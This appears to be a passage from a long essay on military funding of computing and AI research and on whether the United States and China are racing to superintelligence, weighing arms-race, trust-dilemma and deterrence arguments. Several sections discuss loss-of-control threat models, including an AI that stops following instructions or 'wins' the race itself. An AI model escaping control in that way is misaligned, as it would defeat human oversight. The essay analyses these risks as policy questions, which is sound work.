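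Suchman returned to the subject forty years after her article on Strategic Computing. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) describes "mutual enlistment", in which researchers take up military problems to improve their chances of a grant, and officials borrow researchers' ideas and promises when they write the next call for proposals.

### "Basic" research in military grants

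Widder and colleagues started with 46,175 calls for proposals from the US government's public grants database. They kept the 9,292 from the Defense Department, then narrowed these to 7,187 PDF documents issued between late 2007 and late 2023. To help them choose which documents to read closely, they built a searchable database and grouped calls with nearly identical titles to find programmes that the department reissued regularly. They also sorted passages by theme using a topic model, a statistical method that finds words that tend to occur together.

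Widder and colleagues focused mainly on "basic" research, which seeks knowledge without a specific application in mind and which many academics consider morally different from weapons work. They followed three series of calls that the department classifies as basic: one mostly for science and engineering, one for faculty fellowships, and one for social science.

They found that the calls often tied basic research to military goals. The 2024 fellowship call quotes a definition of basic research as work done without specific applications in mind, then requires a connection to long-term national security. It also aims to train students for the defence workforce. An Army call for research on lidar, which measures distance with laser light, mentions its possible use in aiming artillery. Another basic-research call, on the "Internet of Battlefield Things", offers a route to funding for applied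 work.

The best evidence that aims changed comes from the fellowship's neuroscience topic, where a military aim replaced a beneficial one. In 2016 officials wanted devices linking brains to machines partly to help people recover from traumatic brain injuries, though the topic also covered soldiers' mental performance when short of sleep. In later calls, officials wanted such devices to connect soldiers with AI systems.

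*Basic Research, Lethal Effects* also identifies a recurring argument, which it calls "one small problem". An official praises a method, notes that it fails in realistic conditions, and asks for research to fix it. A 2021 call for research, for instance, described reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, as successful at chess and Go but unlikely to work on practical problems. DARPA's story about the radar follows the same pattern. Suchman told the journalist Justin Hendrix (2021), in *AI and National Security*, that people treat AI's limits as a reason to spend more when the limits should make them hesitate. Yet most research, including medical research, proceeds by finding a flaw and paying someone to fix it, so the pattern is worrying only if the finished system would be harmful.

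A more serious limitation of these documents as evidence about use is that a call for proposals records only what officials hope to fund. It does not show who won the money, what the winners did with it or whether a soldier ever used the result. Widder and colleagues describe their readings as indicative and say that a study of awarded contracts would deepen their work. They did not measure how often basic-research calls mention weapons, or compare those calls with a civilian agency's.

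Researchers may also promise battlefield uses and then study what already interested them. That would weaken the link between a funding call and the research it produces, but the military would still gain findings to draw on and graduates who are used to working with it.

### From purpose to use

Some DARPA calls have a clearly military purpose. In 2010 the agency asked for a camera for unmanned ground vehicles that could recognise events such as a car approaching a checkpoint, and report them by text message. In 2019 it asked for technology to give American forces "increased lethality in an era of eroding dominance". But "killing, spying and command" is too narrow a description of military problems, which also include more ordinary ones such as planning transport and analysing medical data.

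People often use a capability for the purpose that justified it. CNA (2017), a research organisation that works for the US military, traces new surveillance platforms, battle-management systems and precision weapons to advances in microelectronics and information technology in the 1970s and 1980s. American planners wanted a non-nuclear advantage over the Soviet Union, and the new technology helped provide one.

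A project with a harmful aim may fail to produce a harmful capability. Star Wars cost $22 billion over eight years, according to Finn and DuPont, and nobody ever built the missile shield. A failed project may still waste money and talent that could have gone to something better.

### What a race adds

Talk of a race helps officials justify military research. The Congressional Research Service (2018) reported that potential rivals were putting pressure on the United States to compete in military AI. A 2020 social-science call, quoted by Widder and colleagues, stated that the world was in a race to develop AI "regardless of whether possessing AI capabilities equates with power". The call presented the race as a reason for research but left open whether AI capabilities bring power.

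Suchman considers the language of arms races self-serving. In her conversation with Hendrix, she argued that it makes investment look necessary to people who might otherwise see it as a choice. But as with the agencies that met in 2016, the claim may be self-interested and still be true.

Military spending can grow without giving the military a larger share of computing. Military money dominated American computer science in the early 1980s, but companies now hold the largest AI clusters, so a defence budget could grow quickly while commercial aims still shaped most of the field. The military remains more important at some universities. Carnegie Mellon gets 42 per cent of its research funding from the Defense Department, according to Widder and colleagues.

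Objectors in the 1980s did face consequences. Finn and DuPont report that the organisers of a major computing conference refused CPSR a booth, and that some members lost opportunities because military funding was so widespread. Members of another activist group who worked on defence contracts risked their security clearances. Managers at PARC did not support CPSR's activism, but they did not threaten its members either. CPSR had 3,100 paying members at its peak in 1988–89 and shrank after the Cold War eased. The nuclear arms race made protest risky for some people but gave many others a reason to join, so it is an overstatement to say that objectors were silenced.

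### Defence, deterrence and accuracy

Supporters of military research object that the argument assumes its conclusion by counting defence as harm. An army that can defend its country may never have to fight, and DARPA expected its new systems to make a major war less likely by helping American forces hold off larger armies. In *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, Konaev, Chahal and colleagues list protecting service members, American citizens and allies among the Defense Department's stated aims for AI. If the systems achieve those aims, refusing to build them could lead to deaths.

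Critics dispute that military dominance brings safety. Suchman suggests that it can help create the hostility it is supposed to guard against. CPSR's founders wrote that some weapons systems "contribute less to our security than to our common peril". Augarten warned that Star Wars, though defensive, would have to respond within minutes, perhaps before the president could approve, and might make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

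The supporters are right that a military purpose is not automatically harmful, but that does not settle whether a particular system is worth building. A radar that warns of an attack and a computer that launches missiles in response both contribute to deterrence, but an error in the computer is far more dangerous.

A related reply is that AI could spare civilians by making weapons more accurate. In *The Hypocrisy of the Techno-Moralists in the Coming Age of Autonomy* (2019), Frank Hoffman, a retired Marine officer and former Pentagon official, argues that denying AI to American forces would probably lengthen wars and increase suffering, possibly among civilians too. He also points to a 2012 directive that requires commanders to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

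Suchman answers that hitting a target precisely is different from choosing the right target. A missile can strike exactly the house an analyst selected, even if the analyst was wrong about who lived there. She says software can learn to tell cats from dogs because those categories are stable, but who counts as a combatant is much less certain. She adds that strikes that break the laws of war would not be justified just because they killed fewer people than carpet bombing.

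Her distinction weakens the claim that accurate weapons necessarily protect civilians, but it does not refute Hoffman's claim that wars without AI would be worse. Deciding between them would require comparing civilian deaths in similar operations with and without AI, which neither does. Suchman says that about 2 per cent of those killed in remote operations were identified targets, but even a reliable figure would not show how many people would have died otherwise.

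### The civilian benefits

Military money has also paid for technology that civilians use every day. DARPA funded the ARPANET, an experimental computer network that gave way around 1990 to the civilian National Science Foundation's network, NSFNET, and soon afterwards to the commercial internet. In its 1983 plan, DARPA also warned against underestimating the economic value of non-military spin-offs from Strategic Computing.

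The ARPANET is strong evidence that a military sponsor does not determine how people will use a technology. It is weaker evidence that military funding is a good way to obtain civilian technology, because a civilian agency might have built a similar network sooner or for less money, and one success cannot show what other research the money could have supported. The ARPANET also began when DARPA was, on Jacky's account, a benevolent sponsor of general research, so the critics can welcome it and still oppose programmes that tie research closely to weapons.

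### Refusing the work

A common objection to refusing military work is that someone else will do it. Hoffman writes that about 5 per cent of Google's employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to train algorithms to analyse surveillance video, and that Google withdrew. But the Pentagon had other companies to turn to. Microsoft's president promised the military all of the company's technology, and Amazon's chief executive warned that the country would be in trouble if big technology companies refused to work with the Pentagon. If the most conscientious engineers leave, those who remain may also be less likely to object when a system is unsafe.

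Hoffman worries more about foreign competition. He argues that refusal would give "less constrained competitors" an advantage and put American troops in more danger.

His argument does not fit easily with the claim that refusal changes nothing. If the country would fall behind without the engineers who refuse, their refusal matters a great deal; the country loses little only if others can do the job equally well. Hoffman himself says that employees have some influence because their skills are rare.

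Researchers who refuse military work can also inform the public. After resigning, Parnas wrote a series of reports on why Star Wars would fail, and CPSR circulated them. He would have found it harder to make that case from inside a panel whose members were excited by the money.

However, an American engineer who refuses a military contract has no control over what the Chinese military builds. Suchman's answer is international agreement. In 2021 she said that about 30 countries supported a ban on weapons that choose and attack targets automatically, while the United States opposed one. Without such an agreement, critics have to show that building a system is more dangerous than letting a rival be the only one to have it.

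### Whether the military aim makes the difference

The funding argument holds only if military aims lead people to use computing differently than they would if civilians had paid for the same technology. An army's use of AI is not enough to show this, because an army can adopt technology that others developed.

Deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, does not fit the critics' argument well. Until about 2020, the military grant calls that Widder and colleagues read mostly treated it as unsuitable. One from 2018 described its "crippling fragility", and several barred applicants from using it. Officials generally asked for new techniques shortly after academics had taken them up, so in these calls, at least, the military was following the field more than leading it. If an army can take image-recognition software from a company and put it on a drone, cutting grants to universities will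 do little to prevent that.

Military aims matter more when someone adapts general technology for war. Ordinary photo apps are not built to watch a checkpoint from an unmanned vehicle, so somebody has to pay to develop that ability, which takes training examples of the relevant events and trials in realistic conditions. By contrast, DARPA and the National Science Foundation jointly sought energy-efficient hardware in 2019 that could learn from new data in real time. Because a civilian agency wanted it too, removing the military's share of the funding would not necessarily have changed how people later used the hardware.

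A direct test would take military-funded and civilian-funded projects that were similar at the start and follow them from grant to eventual use. If the military-funded projects led to weapons much more often, that would support the critics. If both led to weapons equally often, the critics would do better to oppose the technology, or the decision to put it into weapons, than the source of the money.

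## The case against racing for speed

Other critics object more to the haste than to military funding. In supercomputing, they complained mainly about waste. In AI, where some people expect the winner to gain lasting power over everyone else, they argue that racing could start a war or produce a system nobody can control.

### The race for FLOPS

In December 2010, a month after China's Tianhe-1A took first place in the TOP500, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology advised Barack Obama against making speed records the goal. Its report, *Designing a Digital Future*, argues that "a single-minded focus on maintaining clear superiority in terms of FLOPS count" would probably not serve the national interest. The council called such a contest an "arms race", meaning competition over a benchmark rather than weapons.

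Part of the council's complaint was that Linpack rewards fast arithmetic on dense systems of equations, while American agencies also needed computers that could respond in real time and search huge datasets. For example, an FBI analyst working out a terrorist group's command structure from its phone calls and emails has to trace links through a large network. The council expected a forthcoming benchmark, Graph500, to be a better guide for such tasks.

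The council also feared that buying the current generation of machines would "crowd out" research on the next one. This was hard to notice in the federal budget. Agencies reported spending more than $4 billion a year on research and development in networking and information technology, but much of that money paid for computing that supported other fields, so a government could buy more machines and appear to be funding more computer science. Reviewers examined the 100 largest awards that the National Institutes of Health had counted as such spending, worth nearly $600 million, and classed only 2 to 11 per cent of the money as research on computing itself.

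That research mattered because chips were approaching physical limits on heat and on how fast data can move between them. A country that kept buying larger versions of existing designs might lose to one that found a new approach, and PCAST wanted the United States to "leapfrog" its rivals by finding one. Better algorithms could also increase speed more than better hardware. The council cites Martin Grötschel, an expert in optimisation, on a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. This is one favourable example. Rivals can use published algorithms too, so such research may do more for science than for a national lead.

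Gropp (2011) proposed in *High-performance computing in the PCAST Report* that machines be judged by "sustained performance", the ability to compute effectively on a wide range of problems. He was not neutral, as he had helped to draft the council's report and was a principal investigator on Blue Waters, a supercomputer with that aim. But supercomputers' much lower scores on HPCG support his technical point. He also warned that the expense of machines built along existing lines might leave too little money for new kinds of computing.

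PCAST suggested that agencies choose measures to suit their own work rather than replace Linpack with another single number, because needs had become too varied, bottlenecks kept shifting, and a breakthrough might come in some respect nobody had thought to measure. An agency might measure the time to finish a particular calculation, the delay when processors exchange data, power consumption, the average time between failures, or the time to write a program. PCAST also proposed spending part of the budget on risky research with loosely defined aims.

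The council still thought it imprudent to fall significantly behind on benchmarks of practical importance, and it hoped that leapfrogging would preserve America's "unrivaled leadership". The officials who met in 2016 shared that aim.

### What changes with AI

Some of PCAST's case also applies to AI. A developer in a hurry may move staff and chips from safety research to making models more capable, much as a government may buy machines instead of funding research. Better algorithms matter in AI too, so chip counts don't fully show who is ahead.

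The advice to leapfrog applies less well to AI. A country that loses first place in the TOP500 can run the same simulations the next day and build a faster machine a few years later, so the loss is largely symbolic. A lead in AI capability might grow, because AI can help build better AI. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* raises the possibility that superintelligence would be a "wonder weapon", able to override cyber defences and disable an enemy's command systems. A country that faced such a weapon might not have another chance to catch up.

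*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) builds this difference into its definition of a race. A race needs a finishing line, which is why countries do not race for GDP. In AI the line is a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for its holder to dominate the world. A state is racing if it makes its decisions about advanced AI mainly to get there first. Such a state avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its rival's. By this definition, a government that only wants its companies to sell more AI is not racing.

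Several opponents of racing accept for the sake of argument that AI will someday give someone such an advantage, and try to show that racing would still be a mistake.

### The Manhattan trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from two beliefs that a supporter of racing needs: that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act to protect their own survival. The paper argues that anyone who holds both beliefs should also expect three dangers.

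The first danger is war. If an American project could soon disarm China, Chinese leaders would have a reason to stop it before it finished, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres and chip factories. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this risk:

- China might not realise what was at stake. But then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either.
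- China might not know how far the project had got. But data centres, electricity use and supply chains are hard to hide.
- China might think it could win. But that implies a contest so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

Spying adds to the difficulty of racing. If China can steal the results, the American lead shrinks; otherwise, China has more reason to attack.

A fourth possibility is that China would know it was losing but still hold back for fear of American nuclear retaliation. Katzke and Futerman answer that Chinese leaders might expect a limited attack to stay limited. That is enough to make war a serious risk, though it does not show how likely war would be.

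The second danger is losing control of the system. An AI that could defeat every army would also threaten the state that built it if it stopped following instructions. Katzke and Futerman add that a lead is likely to be decisive only if capabilities improve too fast for rivals to catch up. That pace would leave engineers little time to develop new methods of control, and existing ones might not work on a much stronger system. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, so someone who expects control to be easy can accept their reasoning and still think the risk is small.

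The third danger arises even if the system does what its owners want. The company, project leader or officials in charge of it would have an enormous advantage over their fellow citizens, which would make a coup easier. Aschenbrenner wants democracies to win to protect freedom, but a secret crash programme would give voters and legislators little say. Superintelligence would concentrate power whenever it arrived, but going slower would leave more time to design laws and institutions to limit that power.

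Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum offer a longer list of possible catastrophes, defined as events that kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm. Two of them would develop more slowly than war or a sudden takeover. Repeated disruptions could leave society too fragile to recover, or people could gradually hand over decisions to AI because anyone who refused would fall behind. The risks rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one is little reason to reject the others. If five independent risks were 3 per cent each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 14 per cent. But the case against racing depends on how much racing adds to each risk, and companies could hand over decisions to AI without any race between states.

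Supporters of racing argue that slowing AI could also slow safety research, because researchers may need powerful systems to study and AI's help in studying them. This is a reasonable objection to a slowdown that merely delays everything. It is less persuasive against stopping at each new level of capability for long enough to test it, which a racer can seldom do without falling behind.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

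Katzke and Futerman think these dangers make the race a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do so. Someone who accepts the dangers might still feel compelled to race if they see it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced.

The table compares the two. The prisoner's-dilemma numbers come from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who use them to illustrate the racers' view before arguing against it. Higher numbers are better for the state, and they are comparable only within a column.

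| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both states hold back | 3 | 10 |
| Only this state races | 4 | 2 |
| Both states race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the trust dilemma, a state's best choice depends on p, the probability that its rival will hold back. Holding back is worth 10p on average. Racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is therefore better when

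10p > 1 + p, or p > 1/9.

On these numbers, a state should hold back even if it thinks there is only a 12 per cent chance that its rival will do the same. Katzke and Futerman conclude that an agreement could work even with imperfect inspectors. But the threshold depends heavily on how much better it is for both states to hold back than for both to race. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, a state would need to be more than 50 per cent confident that its rival would hold back. The numbers only illustrate the argument and are not evidence that real governments are in a trust dilemma.

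### From racing to war

Rendall and colleagues also name three risks of a race to superintelligence: a rival could overtake the country that started it, the race could lead to war, or humanity could lose control of AI. The first risk arises because at most one country can win, and a government that acts as if it is in a race may provoke a rival into joining and then lose to it.

Uncertainty about the balance of power could lead to war. Governments may judge the military value of AI differently, so both sides in a dispute could expect to win. Secret cyberattacks would make such mistakes more likely, because a government might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its military systems.

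AI could shorten the time for decisions. If one side's forces react within seconds, the other may feel pressure to automate its own, perhaps even the launch of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating launch decisions, and the idea might appeal to a weaker state that is losing ground. Several nations have promised not to do this, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such a limit. They grant that AI might be more rational than a frightened general, but it might also miss context that a person would understand, or an enemy might trick it.

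Finally, the side that is behind may be tempted to strike first, a danger that Aschenbrenner also recognises. Taiwan increases this danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and its disputed status already raises fears of war between the United States and China.

Some weak evidence supports this last step. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to build transformative AI in which the players who were behind regularly turned to military conflict, but players in a game do not risk their own cities. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons why real leaders might not attack: leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might fail to destroy the rival's programme, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. But the United States was willing to risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might take a similar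 risk if it saw clear signs that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes opposing views on whether speed makes war more likely. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which neither side knows what the other's AI can do, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous because it leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on openness as well as speed, and competitors usually have reasons to keep secrets. Karl Mueller adds that a government may attack merely because it believes its rival is about to acquire the means for a disarming strike.

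### Fearon's doubts

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon questions whether AI could make nuclear deterrence fail. Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so even a country with far better conventional forces cannot safely invade a nuclear power. AI could change this only if it made possible the kind of disarming strike that Aschenbrenner imagines.

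Fearon considers how AI might make a successful first strike possible and suggests countermeasures. If AI could hack the systems that control a country's nuclear weapons, the country could disconnect those systems from outside networks. If AI could build a perfect missile defence, the enemy could smuggle small nuclear devices into the defended country in advance, much as criminals smuggle drugs. If AI could predict a general's plans, the general could choose between them by tossing a coin in private. A successful first strike would also require a huge number of things to go right, and nobody could rehearse it, so a government would struggle to trust even an excellent AI's forecast.

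He admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, though he suspects nuclear weapons would then be among the lesser worries. More generally, he thinks that anyone who believes AI could do anything physics allows has no good reason to race for it, because no safeguards would be strong enough for them to trust even their own government with it.

Some of Fearon's countermeasures would be frightening in themselves. If governments hid nuclear devices in each other's cities, they might preserve deterrence, but they would create new opportunities for accidents and theft. Fearon accepts that efforts to restore a threatened deterrent could be costly and dangerous. He worries more that AI will help individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons, a danger that the United States and China have a common interest in limiting.

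Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. People found viruses hard to conceive of before modern medicine, but biological warfare turned out to be a real risk. Their point is a fair warning against assuming that deterrence will survive, but it also counts against confidently predicting that the winner of a race could disarm everyone else.

A commentary published by the Institute for Law & AI argues that if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner will not rule the world, and that if AGI undermines deterrence, it threatens international security whoever wins. This dilemma is incomplete, because a lead could bring great economic or conventional military benefits without world domination. And even if AGI endangers everyone, the loser could still be worse off than the winner.

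### Slowing alone

The main objection to the case against racing is that a state that slows down alone gives the lead to its rival. This objection still holds in the trust dilemma, because in both columns of the table a state does worse if only its rival races than if both do. Katzke and Futerman's model therefore supports restraint only when the rival is likely enough to hold back too.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be justified against a rival that is certain to race. But they think such certainty is implausible and that a state can influence its rival's choice through cooperation or carefully designed deterrence. Cooperation would also preserve most of the benefits people hope to get from racing, at much lower risk.

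An example from Katzke and Futerman shows how much the decision depends on such beliefs. Suppose that American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence. If they do not build it, they see a 20 per cent chance that China will, and they consider Chinese domination as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival would then choose the 10 per cent risk and build it. Changing any of several assumptions would reverse the decision:

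- American restraint might make China less likely to go ahead. If the chance that China builds it fell below 10 per cent, holding back would be safer.
- Racing might cause a war. If leaders thought a war would be equally disastrous and put its probability above about 11 per cent, the total risk of racing would exceed 20 per cent.
- Losing control might be worse than Chinese domination. If China faced the same 10 per cent risk of losing control, holding back would be better for anyone who thought domination less than about 44 per cent as bad.

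The last comparison depends partly on values. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton on the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. During the Cold War, others said "Better dead than Red". Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, fear that officials with that attitude might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

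Fearon's argument gives a state more reason to slow down alone. If nuclear deterrence survives, a nuclear power that came second would not be defenceless, though it might lose money and influence. But an opponent of racing can't rely fully on both this argument and the Manhattan trap, because the trap is most dangerous when a lead would be decisive, which is also when a government has most to fear from falling behind.

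Governments have options between racing and standing still. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient, to deter conflict without disrupting American progress. Rendall and colleagues suggest that even a state acting alone could share methods for keeping AI under control, because no country benefits if its rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that help prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. This precedent is encouraging, but the comparison is imperfect because a method that makes AI follow instructions more reliably could also make it a more useful weapon.

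## Whether the United States and China are running the same race

Most arguments for and against racing assume that there is a race. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge University, disputes that assumption. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026), which Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

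Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is narrower than his title suggests. In The Wire China, he and the researcher Kristy Loke accept that the two countries will go on competing in AI, but deny that China's government is trying to reach AGI first. Ferguson (2026) sees two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke agree with him about the companies, since they think American firms are racing one another to AGI, but they disagree with him about the superpowers.

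Sceptics often conflate four claims, each of which could be true without the others: too little of the spending is military for this to be an arms race, the two countries have no common finish line, China cares more about using AI widely than about superintelligence, and talk of a race helps start one.

### Military and private money

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), the defence analyst Paul Scharre tested the phrase "arms race" against Michael Wallace's academic definition, which requires military spending to grow abnormally fast in two or more countries at once because of their rivalry and not for domestic reasons. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 per cent, sometimes reaching 20 or 25. Scharre thought the United States and China arguably met Wallace's other conditions, such as roughly comparable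 capabilities, but did not meet the one on spending. Bloomberg Government had counted $5 billion of AI research and development in the American defence budget for 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the total. In an interview in October 2025, Scharre still put AI's share at barely 1 per cent.

A small share doesn't quite answer Wallace's question, because spending can be small and still grow quickly. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or about 31 per cent a year before inflation, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. (These sums are smaller than Bloomberg's, presumably because they cover fewer programmes.) But AI is such a small part of the defence budget that this growth barely changes total spending, so Scharre is right by Wallace's definition. If we count only military AI, the American half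 of an arms race could be said to have begun, but establishing the other half would require comparable Chinese figures, which are much harder to find.

Scharre adds that most AI investment is private, and that most of that money does not go into weapons. This is good evidence about who funds AI but weaker evidence about the military consequences, because armies buy from privately funded companies. Palantir has won Defense Department contracts worth up to $10 billion, and in January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, announced a strategy to make American forces "AI-first", according to the Kroc Institute.

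Paul Triolo makes a similar argument about China in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. He writes that all the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian, with few or no links to the military. Outsiders would struggle to check this, and the Chinese military could adopt a civilian model later, as the Pentagon can.

Scharre thinks the competition carries risks. He calls it a security dilemma and accepts that pressure to make military decisions ever faster could become an arms race in the biological sense, in which predators and prey adapt to each other and neither gains.

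### Finish lines

A Lawfare commentary argues that AI competition lacks the finish line that a race implies. It describes military AI as a steady accumulation of dangerous capabilities, with rivals copying one another's knowledge too quickly for any lead to be decisive. Former Pentagon official Colin Kahl argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that the competition is splitting into many domains, including the most advanced models and control of computing infrastructure, and that the United States and China are taking different paths.

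Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* divides AI competition into four types:

- In a simple race, whoever reaches a benchmark first wins. In AI the lead on benchmarks changes monthly and brings no lasting advantage.
- In an arms race, each side relies on secrecy and on denying technology to the other.
- In an innovation race, there are many rounds and many winners, as in robotics.
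- In a platform race, the outcome depends on how widely other people adopt and build on a country's technology.

Asia Society's analysts place the United States mainly in the first two and China increasingly in the last two. This division is too neat, because the two countries share at least one contest, the platform race for users. When David Sacks was the White House's AI adviser, he defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Chinese companies compete in the same race by giving their models away. Neither country needs superintelligence to win it.

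American officials also disagree among themselves about the goal. Members of the Biden administration worried that China would reach AGI first. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser in the Trump White House, has called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction.

A country can still lose a great deal in a contest without a finish line. Scharre, who compares AI to electricity, gives the example of industrialisation. China came late to the steam engine, with disastrous results. In 1790 it produced about a third of the world's manufactured goods and Europe about a quarter. By 1900 China's share had fallen to 6 per cent and Europe's had risen to 62 per cent, and Europeans turned this economic lead into military power.

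The AI race might have a finish line if a system that could rapidly improve itself gave its owner a decisive lead. An essay published by the Lowy Institute expresses doubt about this, partly because Chinese developers have stayed close behind American ones. But their closeness so far doesn't show how much a lead of a few months would matter once AI was doing most of the research.

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, argued in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (Time, 2023) that one side can pull ahead and win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. She compares developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully. One person sees that sprinting might break the ice, but sprints anyway because a clumsier neighbour might go first.

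In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Grace argues that going fast is not clearly good, even from a selfish point of view. She grants that the developers say they are racing and behave accordingly. Her argument is about what they would gain, so evidence that both countries are building as fast as they can would not refute it. She adds that the benefit of winning differs from person to person. Most people have little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but the researchers and investors involved care a lot.

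### What China is trying to do

Chinese policy documents mostly support Ó hÉigeartaigh's view. The AI+ Initiative, the government's fullest statement of its AI strategy, focuses on using AI across industry, mainly to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. According to Transformer, it does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 does say that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but it does not commit to a particular method. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The Chinese term for AGI also translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a widely useful tool more than a machine that surpasses people.

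The government's actions fit these documents. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke report no sign of large investment in a Manhattan-type project, and say that most influential policy advisers in China doubt that AGI is near. Transformer adds that a serious state project to build AGI would need to centralise computing power, which Beijing has made no concerted effort to do. The two accounts are not independent, because the Transformer article's writer has also co-written a paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh.

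Some evidence suggests that the two countries are running the same race. China's 2017 plan aimed for world leadership in AI by 2030, and in October 2025 the Communist Party called for extraordinary measures on chips and basic software. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should rely on itself and gain a competitive edge in AI, according to Transcend's *Beware the hubris of an AI narrative centred on the US and China*. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Reuters report that the authorities had told leading AI figures to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons, a precaution governments don't usually take for people who make factory software. It also cites a Bank of China announcement of 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) in investment.

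Companies in both the United States and China seem to be trying to build AGI, though the American ones have far more money. Chief executives at DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build it. Sceptics tend to pass over these statements because the Chinese companies spend much less than American ones. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, including its stock-market flotation, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. But those figures cover only one AI developer in each country, and Alibaba can pay for research out of its other business. It is also inconsistent to treat American companies' pursuit of AGI as a race and dismiss Chinese companies' pursuit of it as talk.

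This leaves two explanations for the Chinese government's restraint. It may not want a race to AGI, or it may lack the chips and money for one. Kwan Yee Ng, of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, says that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for laboratories with fewer advanced chips and less capital, and that wide adoption of AI suits China's strengths in manufacturing and industrial data. If she is right, China's priorities could change when its chip supply improves. An American official could also use her reasoning to argue that export controls are keeping China from racing.

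Some Chinese scientists seem to disagree with the American approach on principle. Zhu Songchun, who heads a state-backed AGI research institute in Beijing, doubts that ever-larger language models will lead to AGI. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, think true AGI must be able to interact with the physical world. More chips alone would not change their minds, though they might lead companies that already train large language models to revise their plans.

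Public documents would also be unlikely to reveal a secret programme, but the data centres and electricity it would need are hard to hide. The lack of any visible effort to pool computing power is therefore better evidence than the wording of the plans.

### Computing power and the gap between models

Outsiders can only estimate each country's share of the world's AI computing power. According to an estimate that ITPro reported, five large American companies held 71 per cent at the end of 2025. On that estimate, Chinese owners had at most 29 per cent, so the five companies had at least 2.4 times as much. The true ratio must be higher, because the remaining 29 per cent also includes smaller American companies, Europe and the Gulf states. These are shares by owner, and some of the American companies' data centres are outside the United States.

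Single sites show a similar gap. In the autumn of 2026 SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 had about eleven times the computing capacity that Alibaba's Zhangbei site had in January, though Zhangbei may have grown in the meantime.

China has an advantage in electricity. In December 2025 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that China had twice as much energy as the United States, while American chips were "generations ahead" (Van Tran 2025). Van Tran also reports Sacks's estimate that Chinese AI was three to six months behind. Huang and Sacks both wanted to sell American chips abroad, so neither was neutral. But Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, who have no such interest, also say that some Chinese models released in 2024 matched the best Western ones.

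A lag of only a few months is good evidence that Chinese companies are trying hard to keep up. It does not show that they are racing to superintelligence, because a company that sells AI to factories also needs a good model. The small gap is surprising given how much more computing power American companies have. Chinese developers may be using their chips more efficiently or copying methods that others have already found. Copying would explain how a country could stay close behind the leader without trying to overtake it.

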